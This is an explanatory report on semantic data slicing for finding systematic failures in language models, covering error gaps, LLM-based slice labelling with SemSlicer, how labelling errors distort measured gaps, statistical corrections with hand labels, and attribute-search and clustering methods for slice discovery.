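# Semantic data slicing for finding systematic failures in language models

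## What a slice is and what an average score hides

Semantic data slicing is a method for evaluating machine-learning models. An evaluator sorts test inputs into groups, or slices, by what they mean or what they require of the model, then compares the model's error rate on a slice with its error rate on the rest of the test set. Developers more often report a single score for the whole test set, such as the percentage of correct answers. Two models with the same score can fail on quite different kinds of input, and slicing helps identify them.

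A *slice* is a subset of test inputs that share a property. The *slicing criterion* is that property put into words, such as "the comment is about Muslims" or "the question takes several look-ups to answer". The *slicing function* is the procedure for deciding whether each input meets the criterion. It may be a line of code, a person with instructions or a language model with a prompt. The distinction between criterion and function matters because a function can apply its criterion badly. The *error gap* is the error rate inside the slice minus the error rate outside it.

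In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, 160 questions that each asked for a code in a set of linked tables. The model answered 102 correctly. Its error rate was 65% on questions that needed three look-ups to get from a project to its code and 7.5% on questions that needed one, an error gap of 57.5 percentage points. The three-look-up slice contains 52 of the 58 errors. The researchers deliberately built this difficulty into the questions, so the result is more a check on their method than a discovery about the model.

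In several of those errors the model stopped halfway along the chain and returned a vendor's or a subsidiary's code. Stopping early is a *failure mode*, a recurring way of going wrong, which is distinct from the kind of input on which the model goes wrong. Inputs of the same kind can fail in different ways. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, limited models to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) of output and found that 49 of 450 responses by Qwen models to problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, ended without a final answer. An evaluator who saw only a high error rate on mathematics could easily attribute all the errors to faulty reasoning.

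Some methods start without a criterion and let an algorithm look for groups. Most of these use *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The numbers act as coordinates, and texts with similar meanings get points that are close together. *Clustering* then gathers nearby points into groups. In k-means, a common clustering algorithm, the user picks the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k provisional centres. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The groups have no names, so someone still has to work out what their members have in common. Searching for groups with high error rates is usually called *slice discovery*.

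### A thousand test items

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test items with 95% accuracy, and 40 of those items share a property that the model handles badly.

| | Items | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the slice | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Outside the slice | 960 | 30 | 3.1% |
| Whole test set | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The slice is 4% of the data but holds 40% of the errors, and its error rate is about 47 points higher than that of the remaining data. None of this is visible in the overall accuracy of 95%, because the overall error rate is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by size: 0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 3.1% = 5%. With a weight of 0.04, the slice has little effect on the total. Overall accuracy would be 97% if the model got all 40 items right and 93% if it got them all wrong.

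Multiplying the number of items in the slice by the error gap gives the *excess errors*, here about 19. If the model did as well inside the slice as outside it, it would make that many fewer errors, and overall accuracy would rise to 96.9%. A developer who cares only about overall accuracy might reasonably work on something else, but for a user whose inputs all come from the slice, the model is wrong half the time.

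A slice's share of the errors can mislead unless it is compared with the slice's share of the items. A different slice might have 400 items and 20 errors. It would also hold 40% of all the errors, but its error rate would be 5%, the same as everywhere else, so there would be no error gap. Someone who reads only the 50 wrong answers cannot tell the two cases apart.

A model's overall rank can also differ from its rank on a particular kind of task. LMArena (renamed Arena in January 2026) is a website that shows users two models' answers to the same prompt and ranks models by the users' votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes on 53 models. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three of them were in the top five for prompts about data processing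 and analysis, so a company choosing a model to process data would have learned little from the overall ranking. The votes measure preference, which is weaker evidence than correctness. On mathematical prompts where one answer was right and the other wrong, users picked the right one only 74% of the time.

### Surface features and meaning

When test data come in a table, the columns supply the criteria for slicing. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 16 invented loan applications. A model is right on 81% of all the applications, 67% of those from men, and 50% of those from men between 30 and 50. A computer can calculate the accuracy for every combination of sex, age and ethnicity and sort the results.

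Text has no such columns. An evaluator can compute some, such as input length or the presence of a word, and a dataset may come with labels for language or subject. These surface features and metadata work well when the hypothesis is about length or language, but much less well when it is about the text's content.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that flags toxic comments. A developer notices that it has flagged a few harmless comments mentioning Muslims, and suspects a pattern. An obvious slicing function is the regular expression "muslim|islam", a search pattern that selects every comment containing either word. It misses a comment that attacks immigrants with religious ties to Saudi Arabia, and another about Turkey under its ruling party, because neither comment contains those words. A drawback of slicing by meaning is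 that people might dispute whether the comment about Turkey is about Muslims, whereas a regular expression leaves no doubt about what it selects.

Their other example is less open to dispute. In a set of hotel reviews with known topics, they searched for reviews about the hotel's location and measured *recall*, the fraction of a slice's true members that the slicing function finds. Searching for the word "location" gave a recall of 0.059. They then read 30% of the true members and wrote a better pattern, adding phrases such as "far from", "close to" and "neighborhood", which raised recall to 0.65. That figure is generous because they tuned the pattern on some of the same reviews they scored it on.

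The harm done by missing a third of a slice depends on which third is missed. Suppose a slicing function finds 26 of the items in the earlier 40-item slice. If the 26 are typical, the model gets 13 of them wrong, the remaining 7 errors count as outside the slice, and the error gap barely changes, from 46.9 points to 46.2. But if the model does fairly well when the telltale word appears and fails when it doesn't, it might get only 6 of the 26 wrong and all 14 missed items wrong. The measured error rate in the slice is then 23% and the gap is under 19 points. Because the measured slice includes only inputs that contain the word, the developer may well conclude that the suspicion was exaggerated.

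*Semantic slicing* means selecting inputs by what they mean or require, regardless of their wording. SemSlicer, a tool by Yang and colleagues, does this by having a language model answer a yes-or-no question about every input. When Jung and her colleagues clustered the LMArena prompts, they wanted to avoid grouping prompts that merely used the same words, so they had a language model write a short description of each prompt's topic and clustered embeddings of the descriptions.

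Practice has mostly stayed on the surface. Yang and colleagues went through the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where developers share evaluation results, and found 17 kinds of slicing criterion:

| How developers obtained the slice | Kinds of criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Existing annotations | 5 | subject domain, language |
| Simple computation | 6 | length of text, number of answer choices |
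| Regular expressions | 5 | form of the question, libraries used in code |
| Machine learning | 1 | topic |

Topic, the only kind that needed machine learning, occurred 3 times, compared with 65 for subject domain and 61 for length. The survey shows only what people built, which may have been all they wanted. Yang and colleagues argue that people want more. They cite published error analyses, in which researchers wrote down their hypotheses without regard to what a program could select. One study of models that judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another listed eight hypotheses. Half were hard to express in code, such as the hypothesis that a model fails on sentence pairs that require real-world knowledge. Most of the 15 kinds of mistranslation in another study were equally hard to express.

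### Earlier work

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example from radiology. It examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The model had an overall AUC of 0.87. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 on patients with a chest drain, which is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and 0.77 on patients without one. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives the condition threatens, but its overall score was still high because 80% of the positive test cases already had a drain.

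*Hidden stratification* means that a dataset contains subsets nobody has labelled, and a model may do much worse on some of them than its average suggests. One hip-fracture detector caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Medical researchers are still working on the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the metadata developers have, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) examines failures caused by properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains.

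For text, *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced a query language in which a researcher defines a group of inputs exactly, such as "longer than 20 tokens" instead of "long". Exact definitions matter because experts can interpret the same description differently. When Wu and colleagues asked experts to reproduce a group from one published description of a type of error, the resulting groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all the model's errors. The queries could refer to grammar, overlap between question and passage, and entity types such as persons and dates, so they could express more than keywords can, but far less than arbitrary meaning.

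A year later, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, wrote test inputs instead of searching for them. Their method, CheckList, is a grid whose rows are linguistic capabilities, such as negation, and whose columns are types of test. The tester fills each cell with short sentences made from a template, such as variants of "I didn't love the food". A commercial sentiment classifier failed 76.4% of the simple negation tests. A version of BERT, an early language model, had 92.7% accuracy on a standard sentiment benchmark but failed 74.0% of a harder set in which a few neutral words separated the negation from the praise. The failures are real, but a failure rate on sentences written to probe a weakness does not measure how often such sentences occur in use. Measuring that requires finding them in existing data, and Yang and colleagues judged that 32 of CheckList's 41 tests would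 be hard to turn into slices with an ordinary program.

Zeno, the system behind ZenoHub, brought several of these approaches into one interface. A user can define a slice, see the model's accuracy on it, and save an expectation such as "at least 70%" to check against each new version of the model (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, *Zeno*, 2023).

### Proposing a pattern and testing it

The team found the chest drain problem in two steps. A radiologist read through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, which gave the team a hypothesis. He then labelled the positive test cases for drains, including those the model had got right, and the team compared performance on the two groups. Yang and colleagues describe quality assurance for models in general as forming hypotheses and then validating them, and they place slicing in the validation stage. Of the 18 practitioners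 whom Cabrera and colleagues interviewed, only 10 built test sets to check how widespread a suspected failure was. The other 8 did no such testing, and all of them wished they could do more.

A single wrong answer can suggest a hypothesis but is nearly worthless as a test of it. If a model errs on 5% of inputs regardless of topic, it has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong in any set of 40 inputs chosen in advance, even if they share a theme. In conventional software, one failing input is a bug that an engineer can trace and repair. Yang and colleagues point out that machine-learning practice does not treat a lone mistake as a bug, because the goal is accuracy over a distribution of inputs.

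One wrong answer is also not enough to determine why a model failed. Wu and colleagues discuss a question about who created the 2005 theme for the television series *Doctor Who*. The passage says that Murray Gold arranged it, but the model names John Debney, who arranged an earlier version. The second name may have distracted the model, the model may have failed to combine information from several sentences, or both. In other cases like this, the scoring could be at fault.

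Collecting more errors of the same sort helps less than one would expect, because it leaves out similar questions that the model answered correctly. Four of the ten experts in the Errudite study believed that BiDAF, a question-answering model, was prone to distraction by other names or numbers of the same type as the answer. This belief fitted 192 errors, 5.7% of the total. But BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to 80% of all questions whose answer was a name, number or similar entity, and to 79% of those where the passage contained another entity of the same type. The four experts dropped or revised their belief once they built these comparable groups.

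To find out what had caused the 192 errors, Wu and colleagues then replaced each wrongly chosen name with a meaningless symbol and ran the model again. In 48% of cases the model now found the right answer, in 29% it chose another wrong one, and in 23% it picked the same spot in the text, which now held the symbol. So distractors contributed to many of these errors, even though passages with distractors were hardly more difficult on average.

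Testing a proposed slice requires data that played no part in proposing it. An evaluator who searches dozens of properties and keeps the one with the largest error gap will tend to overestimate that gap, because chance partly determines which gap looks largest. The usual safeguard is a *holdout set*, test inputs put aside before the search begins. Repantis and colleagues put aside half of their 160 questions. The error gap for questions with long look-ups was 67 points in the half they used to select patterns and 48 points in the holdout half.

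## Using a language model to label which inputs belong to a slice

To measure an error gap, an evaluator has to know whether each test input belongs to the slice. When no column or search pattern captures the criterion, evaluators have traditionally paid people to read and label the inputs. Yang and colleagues estimate that crowdworkers would cost $432 to label 6,000 online comments for a single criterion, so labeling them for a dozen criteria would cost over $5,000. SemSlicer uses a language model to label the inputs instead, which costs $0.26 to $9.56 per slice.

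### How SemSlicer builds a slicing function

The user supplies a dataset and a criterion, which can be as short as "Muslim". SemSlicer turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question, usually by filling in the template "Is the text related to ...?" If the user writes a longer description, a language model can write the question instead.

As an optional next step, SemSlicer tells a language model that the question performs badly and asks for suggestions and a revised version. A person can also edit the question at this point.

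SemSlicer can then add eight example texts to the prompt, each with its answer. It takes the texts from the user's dataset, either at random or by clustering embeddings with k-means and picking one text from each cluster, which makes the examples more varied. These texts are unlabelled, so a language model labels them too. Because there are only eight, the user can afford a large, expensive model (the *teacher*) for this. If the slice is rare, all eight texts may fall outside it, in which case SemSlicer can ask the teacher to write a few artificial texts that belong to it.

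A cheaper model, the *student*, then labels the whole dataset. It receives the question, the examples and one text at a time, and answers only yes or no. Yang and colleagues did not have it write out its reasoning first, because doing so helped only sometimes and slowed labelling a lot. Their teacher was GPT-4 Turbo and their student was Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11 billion parameters. Both were sensible choices in 2024 but are now far behind the best models. On two graphics cards, the student took about 7 minutes to label 6,000 comments without examples in the prompt and about twice as long with them.

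### How accurate the labels were

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four datasets that already had membership labels. In CivilComments, crowdworkers had marked which demographic groups each comment refers to. HateCheck and AdaTest consist of sentences that researchers wrote about known groups or topics, and the Amazon reviews come with product categories.

The accuracy measure was *F1*, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of inputs labelled "in" that truly belong to the slice. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is closer to the lower of the two. A slicing function with 35% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 49%.

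| Setting | Average F1 | Cost per slice |
|---|---|---|
| Template question, no examples | 63.0% | $0.26 |
| Template question, examples labelled by the student | 69.9% | $1.68 |
| Template question, examples labelled by the teacher | 71.6% | $1.69 |
| Question edited by a person, no examples | 71.9% | $8.13 |
| Question edited by a person, examples labelled by the teacher | 75.9% | $9.56 |

The person who did the editing was one of the researchers, so other users might gain less from it. Automatic refinement was erratic. When a language model revised the template question, average F1 fell to 58.2%, and on hotel reviews about price it fell from 95.9% to 24.4%. The revised question is therefore worth reading before using it to label thousands of inputs.

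Results were much worse on rare slices. The best automatic setting had an average F1 of 85.4% on HateCheck, where every slice made up at least 12% of the data, and 56.8% on CivilComments, where none made up more than 3%. For comments about men, which were 2.5% of the data, F1 was 29.8%. Rarity is probably only part of the explanation, since HateCheck's sentences are also shorter and each targets a particular group by design.

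Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the crowdworkers' labels. Yang and colleagues read 40 comments that SemSlicer had put in a slice and the crowdworkers had not, from four slices with low precision. They judged that 24 did belong, such as comments mentioning "Pride" (for the slice about homosexuality) or "scripture" (for the slice about Christians). If that proportion held generally, a measured precision of 30% would really be 72%. But they were judging their own tool and knew how it had labeled the comments. The template also asks whether a text is "related to" a group, which is a looser criterion than whether it refers to one, so some disagreements may reflect different criteria rather than a mistake by either SemSlicer or the crowdworkers.

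A slicing function can also return the wrong slice because the user chose the wrong criterion, even if it applies that criterion correctly. Yang and colleagues tried SemSlicer with a researcher who was studying whose moral judgements language models agree with. The researcher first asked for texts about "gender" and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. After reading them, the researcher realised that the relevant texts were about power imbalance between the sexes, and changed the criterion to "power imbalance". SemSlicer produced three new slices in 7 minutes, and the researcher agreed with most of the labels. This is an anecdote about one person, but it illustrates how cheap labelling lets users revise a criterion when few would pay crowdworkers to label the data again.

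Finally, Yang and colleagues checked whether imperfect labels were good enough to find weaknesses. According to the datasets' own labels, the tested models were significantly less accurate on 7 of the 26 slices than on the dataset as a whole. Using SemSlicer's labels, they found all 7, plus one false positive, the HateCheck slice about gay people.

### Newer models as labellers

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave the same written instructions to 13 language models, 165 crowdworkers and three PhD students (the researchers themselves). The 14 tasks came from published political science, and each was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it concerns fiscal policy. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

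On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the students' average was 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did. Recent models therefore seem to label about as well as an attentive reader with no training on the task. A trained team would be a harder standard to match, because the students did no practice round and never discussed difficult cases.

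Much of the disagreement came from the texts and the instructions. On the seven more reliable tasks, the models matched a student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, and 66% when they did not. Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote one vague set of instructions to make clearer what to include and exclude. Agreement among the students (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too, although two small ones got worse. An evaluator with limited time might do better to work on the wording of the criterion than to compare models.

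Rare slices remain hard to assess. In four of the tasks, fewer than 14% of texts were positive, and the students agreed on over 85% of texts even though alpha was below 0.45. People who answer "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time. Similarly, a slicing function that always answers "no" is 98% accurate on a slice that makes up 2% of the data.

Two studies of linguistic annotation differ on whether models annotate as well as people. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the task was to decide whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 passages from Reddit. The best of more than 40 model configurations scored 94.5%, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because the best configuration was chosen after scoring. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports agreement of 0.794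 between the best model and people, and 0.872 between people. A smaller open model reached only moderate agreement, so using a small student model may still reduce accuracy when the criterion is difficult.

### How labelling errors shrink an error gap

Suppose the slicing function's mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's mistakes. This means the tested model has the same error rate on slice members that the slicing function misses as on those it finds. It also has the same error rate on non-members that the function wrongly includes as on those it correctly excludes.

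Let *a* be the tested model's true error rate inside the slice and *b* its error rate outside. Let *p* be the slicing function's precision, and *m* the share of true members among the inputs it labels "out". The inputs labelled "in" are then a mixture of members and non-members, and so are the inputs labelled "out":

- Measured error rate inside = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*
- Measured error rate outside = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

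Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

**Measured gap = (*p* − *m*) × (*a* − *b*)**

Since *a* − *b* is the true gap, labelling errors multiply it by *p* − *m*. This factor is 1 only if the labels are perfect. If they are imperfect but better than chance, it lies between 0 and 1, so the measured gap is smaller than the true gap.

If 200 of 10,000 inputs (2%) belong to the slice, a slicing function with 80% recall finds 160 of them and misses 40. If it also has 97% *specificity*, it correctly leaves out 97% of the 9,800 non-members and wrongly includes the other 294. The measured slice then has 454 inputs, of which only 160 belong, so precision is 35%. Among the 9,546 inputs labelled "out", 0.4% are members. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 0.352 − 0.004 = 0.348, so a true gap of 30 points appears as about 10.

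With the same recall and specificity, the damage depends heavily on how common the slice is:

| Slice's share of the data | Precision | Members among inputs labelled "out" | Measured gap when the true gap is 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11.8% | 0.1% | 3.5 points |
| 2% | 35.2% | 0.4% | 10.4 points |
| 20% | 87.0% | 4.9% | 24.6 points |
| 50% | 96.4% | 17.1% | 23.8 points |

For a rare slice, wrongly included inputs cause nearly all the error in the measured gap. In the 2% example, raising recall from 80% to 100% would increase the measured gap only to 12 points, while raising specificity from 97% to 99.5% would increase it to 23. An evaluator could also read the 454 inputs labelled "in", which are under 5% of the dataset, and remove the 294 that don't belong. The measured gap would then be 29.9 points if the 40 missed members are typical of the slice.

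Poor precision distorts the number of excess errors less than it distorts the error gap. The true number is 200 × 0.30 = 60, and the measured number is 454 × 0.104, or about 47, because the overestimated slice size partly offsets the underestimated gap. When precision is poor, ranking rare slices by excess errors is therefore less misleading than ranking them by error gap.

In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021), Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues derived an equivalent factor for comparing a model's performance on two demographic groups when group membership is unrecorded and a second classifier has to predict it. If an evaluator can estimate the factor from a few inputs with known membership, dividing the measured gap by it recovers the true gap. They tested this on football players. One model predicted whether a player's wage was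 above the median, and another predicted from his name whether he was English or German. Using 250 players of known nationality reduced the average error in the estimated gap from 8.3 points to 4.6. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) also corrects a measured disparity using the labelling error rates.

### When labelling errors inflate a gap

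If the two kinds of mistake are related, the measured gap can be too large, and an evaluator can even find a gap where there is none. Suppose the tested model in the earlier example has a 10% error rate both inside and outside the slice. The slicing function still wrongly includes 294 non-members, but now it includes 12% of the non-members that the tested model gets wrong (118 of 980) and only 2% of those that the tested model gets right (176 of 8,820).

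Adding the 16 errors among the 160 members the labeler finds brings the measured slice to 134 errors in 454 inputs, an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 9.1% outside the slice. The measured gap is about 20 points, twice the measured gap in the earlier example, where the true gap was 30 points.

If the same language model performs the task and labels the slice, its errors on both could easily coincide. Suppose an evaluator uses one model to classify comments as toxic or harmless and to identify which comments are about religion. Unfamiliar slang in a comment may lead to errors on both questions. If the model tends to answer "yes" when it misinterprets a comment, the religion slice will fill up with comments that are unrelated to religion but whose toxicity the model misclassified.

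Using a different model for labelling helps only if the two models make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten language models that judge other systems' outputs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and it was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own provider, because a judge will accept a wrong answer that it would also have given. Neither study concerns slice membership, but models that share mistakes about answers may well share them about topics too.

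Labelling errors can also be correlated with the tested model's mistakes when the two models are unrelated. SemSlicer's false alarm on HateCheck is probably an example. The tested model's true accuracy was 70.6% on sentences about gay people and 69.4% overall. If the labelling errors had been independent of its mistakes, the measured accuracy should have been close to these figures, but it was 63.8%. HateCheck also has a slice about trans people, on which the model's accuracy was only 53.3%. If SemSlicer had found every sentence about gay people but also included every sentence about trans people, its F1 would have been 70.5% and the measured accuracy 62.7%, close to the reported 69.7% and 63.8%. The evaluator would then have mistaken a real weakness on sentences about trans people for one on sentences about gay people. This is a guess, because Yang and colleagues do not report which sentences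 SemSlicer mislabelled.

Among the seven slices that were actually weak, the measured shortfall from overall accuracy was too small in five and too large in two. It was 5.7 points instead of 10.7 for CivilComments comments about homosexuality, and 15.4 instead of 12.1 for those about white people. The slice about white people has only about 84 comments, so a few mislabelled ones could explain the difference there.

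The slicing function's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the distortion. Awasthi and colleagues trained seven classifiers to guess people's gender from census data and used each one to measure the same gap in an income model's performance. The classifiers were all between 82.7% and 84.5% accurate, but their estimates of the gap ranged from 10.3 to 20.5 points, when the true gap was 11.5. The independence assumption clearly failed on these data, and dividing by the factor gave a worse estimate than the uncorrected gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that guessed group membership can overstate or understate a disparity, depending on how, among people who truly belong to the same group, the outcome varies with the classifier's estimated probability of membership.

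Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 13 million labels from 18 language models on 37 social science tasks. For 2,361 hypotheses, they tested whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, first with human labels and then with machine labels. Slicing relies on the same kind of comparison, because the tested model errs more often inside a slice than outside it exactly when slice members are more common among its errors than among its correct answers.

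Even the best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, averaged over hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of cases where human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences that human labels showed. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. On several tasks, the models' errors did more harm than the same number of random errors would have.

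These figures may be too pessimistic for current models, because the study included none newer than 2025. Its measure also exaggerates some disagreements, because a tiny change in the labels can push a result across the threshold for statistical significance, and errors were most frequent near that threshold. However, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so ambiguity is a less convincing explanation here than in Nakamura and colleagues' study, where it accounts for much of the disagreement.

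### Correcting the gap with hand-labelled inputs

*Prediction-powered inference* combines machine labels for every input with human labels for a random sample. Its simplest use is estimating the slice's size. In the earlier example, the slicing function puts 4.54% of the 10,000 inputs in the slice. Suppose an evaluator hand-labels 500 random inputs and finds that 10 belong, while the slicing function included 23 of them. The function overcounted by 13, or 2.6% of the sample. Subtracting this from 4.54% gives 1.94%, close to the true 2%.

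The correction works even if the slicing function is inaccurate and its mistakes are systematic. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the machine labels have the same expected average in a random sample as in the full dataset, so the slicing function's bias cancels out. The general formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also gives the machine labels an adjustable weight. With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, so a useless slicing function need not make the estimate worse.

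To correct an error gap, the evaluator can apply the same method to the share of inputs that belong to the slice and the share that both belong to it and were answered wrongly by the tested model. Dividing the second share by the first gives the error rate inside the slice. The evaluator already knows which answers were wrong, so the error rate outside the slice follows by subtraction. In the example with no true gap, the slicing function puts 134 wrong answers in the slice when only 20 belong there. A large enough hand-labelled sample would reveal the surplus, and correcting for it would remove the 20-point gap.

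A random sample must be large to include enough members of a rare slice. Of 500 random inputs, about ten belong to a 2% slice, and at a 10% error rate the tested model gets only about one of those ten wrong. It is more efficient to read all 454 inputs labelled "in" and a random 500 of the 9,546 labelled "out". Only about two of those 500 will be members that the slicing function missed, and each stands for about 19 inputs, so the evaluator will know the function's precision well but its recall poorly. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides confidence intervals for such samples, including when the machine-labelled variable defines the groups.

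*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced *design-based supervised learning*, which corrects the labels themselves before the analysis. Inputs that nobody hand-labelled keep their machine label, 1 for "in" and 0 for "out". For a hand-labelled input, the method subtracts the machine label from the human label, divides the difference by the input's chance of being selected for hand-labelling, and adds the result to the machine label. If the slicing function missed a member that had a 5% chance of selection, its new label is 0 + 1/0.05 = 20, because it represents 20 such inputs. Individual labels can fall far outside the range 0 to 1, but their averages are right. The evaluator has to know each input's chance of selection, which is easy if they designed the sample. The original method treats the label as the outcome of the analysis. Slicing uses the label to define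 groups, but the two shares above fit the original setting.

Machine labels save only some of the work of hand labelling. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that they reduce the number of hand labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the machine labels explain. In the 2% example R² is 0.27, so an evaluator who would have needed 500 hand labels to estimate the slice's size still needs about 365. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) suggests keeping the labelling model's probability for each answer instead of rounding it to yes or no, which is an easy improvement.

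Corrections also make real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that analyses that simply mixed human and machine labels reported a nonexistent difference 30% to 38% of the time. One correction method reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected analyses missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than uncorrected ones. With 1,000 human labels, ignoring the machine labels gave the lowest average rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. Uncorrected labels are therefore reasonable for deciding which slices to examine more closely, since a false alarm wastes only some reading time. An evaluator who intends to publish a gap, or retrain a model because of it, should correct the estimate or rely on human labels.

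All these corrections assume that the human labels are right. Some inputs may have no right answer, like the comment about Turkey that may or may not be about Muslims. Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving such cases unresolved and reporting a range. For the size of a slice, the low end of the range counts every ambiguous input as outside the slice, and the high end counts every one as inside. If 2% of inputs clearly belong to the slice and another 1% are ambiguous, the slice makes up between 2% and 3% of the data. To find the ambiguous inputs, Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several language models and checking where the models disagree, since the models disagreed far more on texts that also divided the students.

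## Discovering slices by attribute search and by clustering

Slice discovery methods look for groups of inputs with high error rates when nobody has a criterion to propose for a slicing function. They usually work in one of two ways. *Attribute search* tries combinations of recorded input properties, such as topic or language. The resulting slices already have descriptions, but the search can only find patterns that can be expressed in terms of those properties. *Clustering* groups inputs whose embeddings are close together. This can reveal patterns that nobody recorded, but the groups have no descriptions.

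### Searching combinations of attributes

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a system that searches tables for slices. A slice is a combination of column values, such as "country = Germany and sex = male". One example is a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average *log loss*, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability, was 0.35 for all 30,000 people and 0.56 for the roughly 400 with doctorates.

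Slice Finder compares each slice with the rest of the data using an *effect size*:

**Effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)**

An effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. People in professional occupations had a higher average loss than men (0.45 against 0.41) but a smaller effect size (0.18 against 0.28). The model did well on women, with a loss of 0.22, so men stand out from everyone else more than professionals do. The formula also works for error rates if a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0. The 40-item slice in this report's first example, with an error gap of 47 points, has an effect size of 1.25.

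Slice Finder requires each slice to reach a minimum effect size, chosen by the user, and to pass a significance test. It ranks slices by fewest conditions, then by largest size, then by greatest effect size.

Searching over attributes is difficult because there are so many combinations. Ten attributes with five values each give 50 slices with one condition, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three. With any number of conditions, there are over 60 million.

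Adding a condition never makes a slice larger, so if a search sets a minimum slice size, it can skip every combination that adds conditions to a slice below that size. If the minimum is 30 inputs and only 20 inputs have a certain value, the search can drop that value and the 945 combinations of two or three conditions that include it. *AutoSlicer* (2022) uses a minimum size this way and also limits the number of conditions in a slice.

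Narrowing a slice also can't increase its number of errors. If a slice has 200 inputs and 6 errors, no part of it with at least 30 inputs can have an error rate above 20%. SliceLine, by Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), scores slices on both error and size, uses bounds of this kind to prune the search, and speeds up the rest with linear algebra. A low error rate is not enough reason to discard a slice, because a slice with 100 inputs and 5 errors might contain a group of 10 inputs with all 5 errors.

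Slice Finder has a further rule, which is to leave a slice whole once it qualifies. Chung and colleagues illustrate this with three abstract attributes, which could stand for properties of test questions. Suppose each question is in English or French, and may include a table or require a calculation. There are 11 possible slices:

| Conditions | Slices | What Slice Finder does |
|---|---|---|
| One | English; French; table; calculation | Tests all 4 and finds that "table" qualifies |
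| Two, without "table" | English and calculation; French and calculation | Tests both |
| Two or three, with "table" | 5 combinations | Skips them |

The rule keeps the results short, but it can hide the source of a problem. If the model fails only on French tables, and these are common enough for "table" to qualify, Slice Finder reports "table" without searching its subsets.

Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which splits the data on one attribute at a time. It puts every input in exactly one slice, so it cannot report overlapping slices. To compare the methods, they planted problems by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen slices. The combination search recovered the affected inputs more accurately than the tree, and k-means clustering did much worse than either. The planted slices were combinations of column values, which gave the combination search and the tree an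 advantage over clustering.

### Attributes written by a language model

Most text datasets have few useful columns to search, but a language model can create them. It can read a sample of the inputs, propose attributes about their meaning, such as "type of reasoning" with values such as "arithmetic" and "comparing dates", and label every input. The search then runs as before, using these attributes as conditions.

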